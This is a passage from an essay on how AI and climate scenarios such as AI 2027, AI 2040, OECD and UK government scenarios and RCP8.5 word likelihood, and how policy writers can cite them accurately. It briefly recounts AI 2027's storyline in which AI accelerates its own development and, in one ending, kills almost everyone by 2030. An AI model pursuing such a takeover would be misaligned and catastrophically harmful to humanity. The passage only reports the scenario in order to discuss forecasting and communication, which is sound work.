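AI researchers can do something similar with levels of ability. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language and creativity, with 5 roughly equal to a person. Some of the experts they consulted expected slow progress up to 2030 but thought that AI would match or surpass people in later decades. An economist can therefore study what would happen to jobs at level 5 without committing to a date, although a minister who has to decide this year whether to retrain accountants will still want an estimated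 date.

### Storylines

In 2018 the climate scientist Ted Shepherd and his colleagues proposed describing some risks through physical climate storylines. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded or how a future one plausibly could. They explicitly assign it no probability in advance, and instead ask what would drive the event and whether those causes are plausible.

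Suppose a storm dropped 100 mm of rain on the coastal town last winter. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so as a first estimate the same storm in a world 2°C warmer would drop

100 × 1.07² ≈ 114 mm

The town's engineers can check whether the drains would handle that. They can also work backward from the amount of rain that would overwhelm the pumps to the kind of weather that would produce it.

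The method separates what scientists know well, such as how much water warm air holds, from what they know poorly, such as whether storms will take a different route. But the poorly known part may matter more. If warming made such storms half as common, the town could face less flooding overall even though each storm was wetter. If bigger drains are cheap, the engineers can manage without knowing how common the storms will be, but the town's treasurer has to compare the drains with a new school and needs some idea of how often they would fail.

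A storyline can also mislead because it is vivid and full of causal detail, and people tend to overrate the likelihood of such accounts. Readers may assume it is likely even when the text says that no probability has been assigned to it.

### A note, a title and a plan

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* describing their medians only as "somewhat longer" than 2027, with a link to their latest forecasts. The AI Futures Project said it had already emphasised its uncertainty several times and wanted to make it clearer.

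The link is the most useful part of the note, because readers can follow it to newer forecasts without anyone having to change the story. The phrase "somewhat longer" is the weakest part, since Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, four years after the date in the title. A probability would have been more helpful. For example, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even after moving his median to 2030.

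One reader suggested a new title, such as "If AI was 2027". Kokotajlo replied that renaming the story seemed to have major drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the team had said from the beginning, but conceded that they might have to do it. He preferred to publish an explanation of the forecasts and a second story, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's later median. The explanation appeared in January 2026, but the group's next big scenario was *AI 2040*. This was a missed opportunity to show the uncertainty through two detailed stories with different years in their titles, which would have worked better than a note.

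The team chose the title after a survey. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", which echoed his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". He later thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. A critic pointed out that the story has just a few paragraphs about superintelligence and is mostly about how and when powerful AI arrives. So the year in the title fits the story, but it misleads readers about how sure the authors were.

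Lifland admitted on AXRP that the name led more people to focus on the date than the team had anticipated. He thought this was partly good, since many readers came to believe that AI could advance quickly, which was close to what the team wanted to say. The story also got more attention than he had expected. The year in the title may have helped, and if so, a more careful title would have drawn fewer readers.

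The AI Futures Project labeled its scenario as a plan in the title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's launch post called the plan plausible enough to aim for, and Scott Alexander called it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

At least one news outlet, Semafor, recognized the purpose and reported that the group was "advocating" for cooperation between the United States and China. The same article described *AI 2027* as a "gloomy prediction" in which humanity doesn't survive, and left out the ending in which it does. One article is thin evidence, but it fits the idea that readers notice a purpose more readily in a title than in a foreword.

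A hurried reporter could still misread the year and write that the group now expects superintelligence in 2040, when in the story it would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. A recommendation also needs its assumptions stated. One reader commented under the launch post that the plan seems to depend on political leaders seeing AI as inseparable from competition with China by 2028, and that it leaves out the chance that Washington will take over the AI companies. He asked the group to at least list such political assumptions.

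### How official AI scenarios word likelihood

Official bodies that publish AI scenarios tend to call them plausible without giving probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues present four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Government Office for Science presents five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". *AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a one-day exercise that CIGI hosted in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. All three publications still use wording that implies something about likelihood.

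| Publisher | What it says about likelihood | Wording that implies more |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | All four are plausible, with no probabilities | Experts expected AI abilities in line with the two middle scenarios |
| Government Office for Science | Estimates are outside the report's scope | The market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated" |
| CIGI | The most challenging scenarios are plausible | Governments should act now because of "increasing plausibility" |

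The OECD paper is the most helpful of the three because it gives both what the experts expected and the much wider range they thought was possible. Only nine experts were interviewed, and they had little confidence in their own predictions.

British officials expect a concentrated market, which conflicts with one of the five scenarios in their report, "Open Frontier", in which many companies and countries compete to build the best AI. They evidently consider that scenario less likely than its opposite, but a reader has to compare two parts of the report to find this out. In CIGI's phrase, plausibility is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to distinguish from probability.

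A formula that weights each scenario by its probability works only if exactly one of them will come true. The British scenarios do not meet this condition, by design, because the office expects the real future to include elements of each or to move from one to another. They also assume the British government does nothing new, so that departments can test policies against them. A forecast for Britain would have to include what its government is likely to do.

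The number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is, either. For the first British set, presented in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, officials took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that officials deliberately left out largely favourable futures, so a reader who counted scenarios would have concluded that AI could only turn out badly. The 2026 set adds "Augmented Growth", an economic boom with many new jobs, for balance.

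The sets also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their "Progress Stalls" scenario AI stays at about its level at that time until 2030. AI improved so much over the following year that it could now stall only at a higher level. The British set was published four months after the OECD's, and even in its slowest scenario AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than in 2026.

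In "Progress Accelerates", a scenario from an OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, the length of task that AI can complete follows the same accelerating curve that Lifland and Jurkovic used in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the curve a 40% to 45% chance, but Hobbs and colleagues didn't assign it a probability. A newspaper that reported the scenario as "the OECD predicts" would therefore be wrong to call it a prediction, and wrong to attribute it to the OECD, since a working paper doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

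### What a citation should include

A policy writer who cites a scenario has to give readers enough information to avoid the mistakes earlier readers made. Six details are enough to prevent most of them.

| State | So that readers don't |
|---|---|
| The scenario's purpose | Judge a stress test or a recommendation as a forecast |
| Its key assumptions | Take a conditional result as what will happen |
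| Its date | Read "current policies" or "today's AI" as of now |
| What its authors said about likelihood | Supply a probability of 100%, or of zero |
| At least one contrasting scenario | Think there is only one possible future |
| Whether a newer version has replaced it | Rely on assumptions that its makers have dropped |

If the authors gave no probability, a writer citing the scenario should say that too. She can add her own estimate as long as she makes clear that it is hers.

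Here is an invented sentence of a familiar kind about RCP8.5:

> Under business as usual, the world will warm by almost 5°C by 2100.

The number is defensible. Hausfather ran the emissions of RCP8.5 through a recent simple climate model and got 4.9°C in 2100, with a range of 3.7°C to 6.5°C. (The IPCC's older estimate of 4.3°C was an average for 2081–2100.) The trouble is with "business as usual" and "will". A better version would be:

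> Scientists published RCP8.5 in 2011 to represent the high end of the scenarios in the literature. It assumes no climate policy and almost ten times as much coal use by 2100, and under it the world would warm by about 4.9°C. The scientists gave it no probability, and the designers of the newest scenarios consider the emissions in its successor implausible. In their 2026 set, warming reaches about 3.3°C if governments roll back climate policy and 2.9°C if they keep 2025 policies.

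An equally familiar sentence about *AI 2027* might run:

> Experts predict that AI will overtake humanity in 2027 and wipe it out by 2030.

The rule turns it into this:

Five authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess at one path among many. In the story, AI speeds up its own development and far surpasses people by December 2027. It kills almost everyone in 2030 in one ending, and humanity survives in the other. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but expected it to arrive later. OECD scenarios from 2026 range from no further progress by 2030 to AI that broadly surpasses people. In November 2026, forecasters from the group behind *AI 2027* estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody slowed it down.

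The last sentence is needed because a newer forecast doesn't always make an old scenario look less likely. A writer who stopped at "expected it to arrive later" would leave readers thinking the group still doubts the 2027 date.

These versions are several times as long as the originals, so they fit in a briefing paper but not in a speech or a headline. If a writer has space for only one sentence and wants to tell people what to expect, she shouldn't cite a high-end scenario or a story. She can instead write that the climate policies of 2025 lead to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100, or quote the 35% to 65% range with its condition. If she wants to warn people about a danger, she can keep the extreme scenario and start the sentence with "if".

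### Unread disclaimers and blunted warnings

Two cases support the objection that people don't read disclaimers. The note on *AI 2027* had been online for weeks when newspapers reported that its authors had been confident about 2027. Some critics treated Citrini's essay as a forecast, although its preface called it a scenario.

Both of those disclaimers were separate from the claims they applied to, so anyone could quote the story without the note. A condition is harder to lose when it is part of the claim, because an editor who shortens "if governments roll back climate policy, the world could warm by 3.3°C" has to remove the "if" deliberately. Similarly, in experiments on the IPCC's likelihood terms, readers did better with the numbers printed beside each term than with a separate key. Some editors will still cut the condition, and no rule for policy writers can prevent that.

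The other objection is that careful wording weakens a warning. Lifland told AXRP that a story makes the danger feel more real and urgent than an abstract argument does. He may well be right, and a paragraph with dates, medians and a contrasting scenario will move fewer people than "AI could kill us all by 2030".

A careful statement can still be alarming. Under the Medium scenario, in which governments keep their 2025 policies, Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance that warming exceeds 4°C by 2150. This is a stronger warning than any based on RCP8.5, because critics can't dismiss it by pointing out that the coal boom RCP8.5 assumes isn't happening. An exaggerated warning can also damage scientists' credibility later, as the reaction to the end of RCP8.5 suggests.

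Vague hedges weaken a warning. The Government Office for Science writes that without government intervention AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms". A minister can't tell whether "could" means a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and would probably act differently in each case. When Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030, he estimated about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. That forecast is also uncertain, but a minister can use it to plan.
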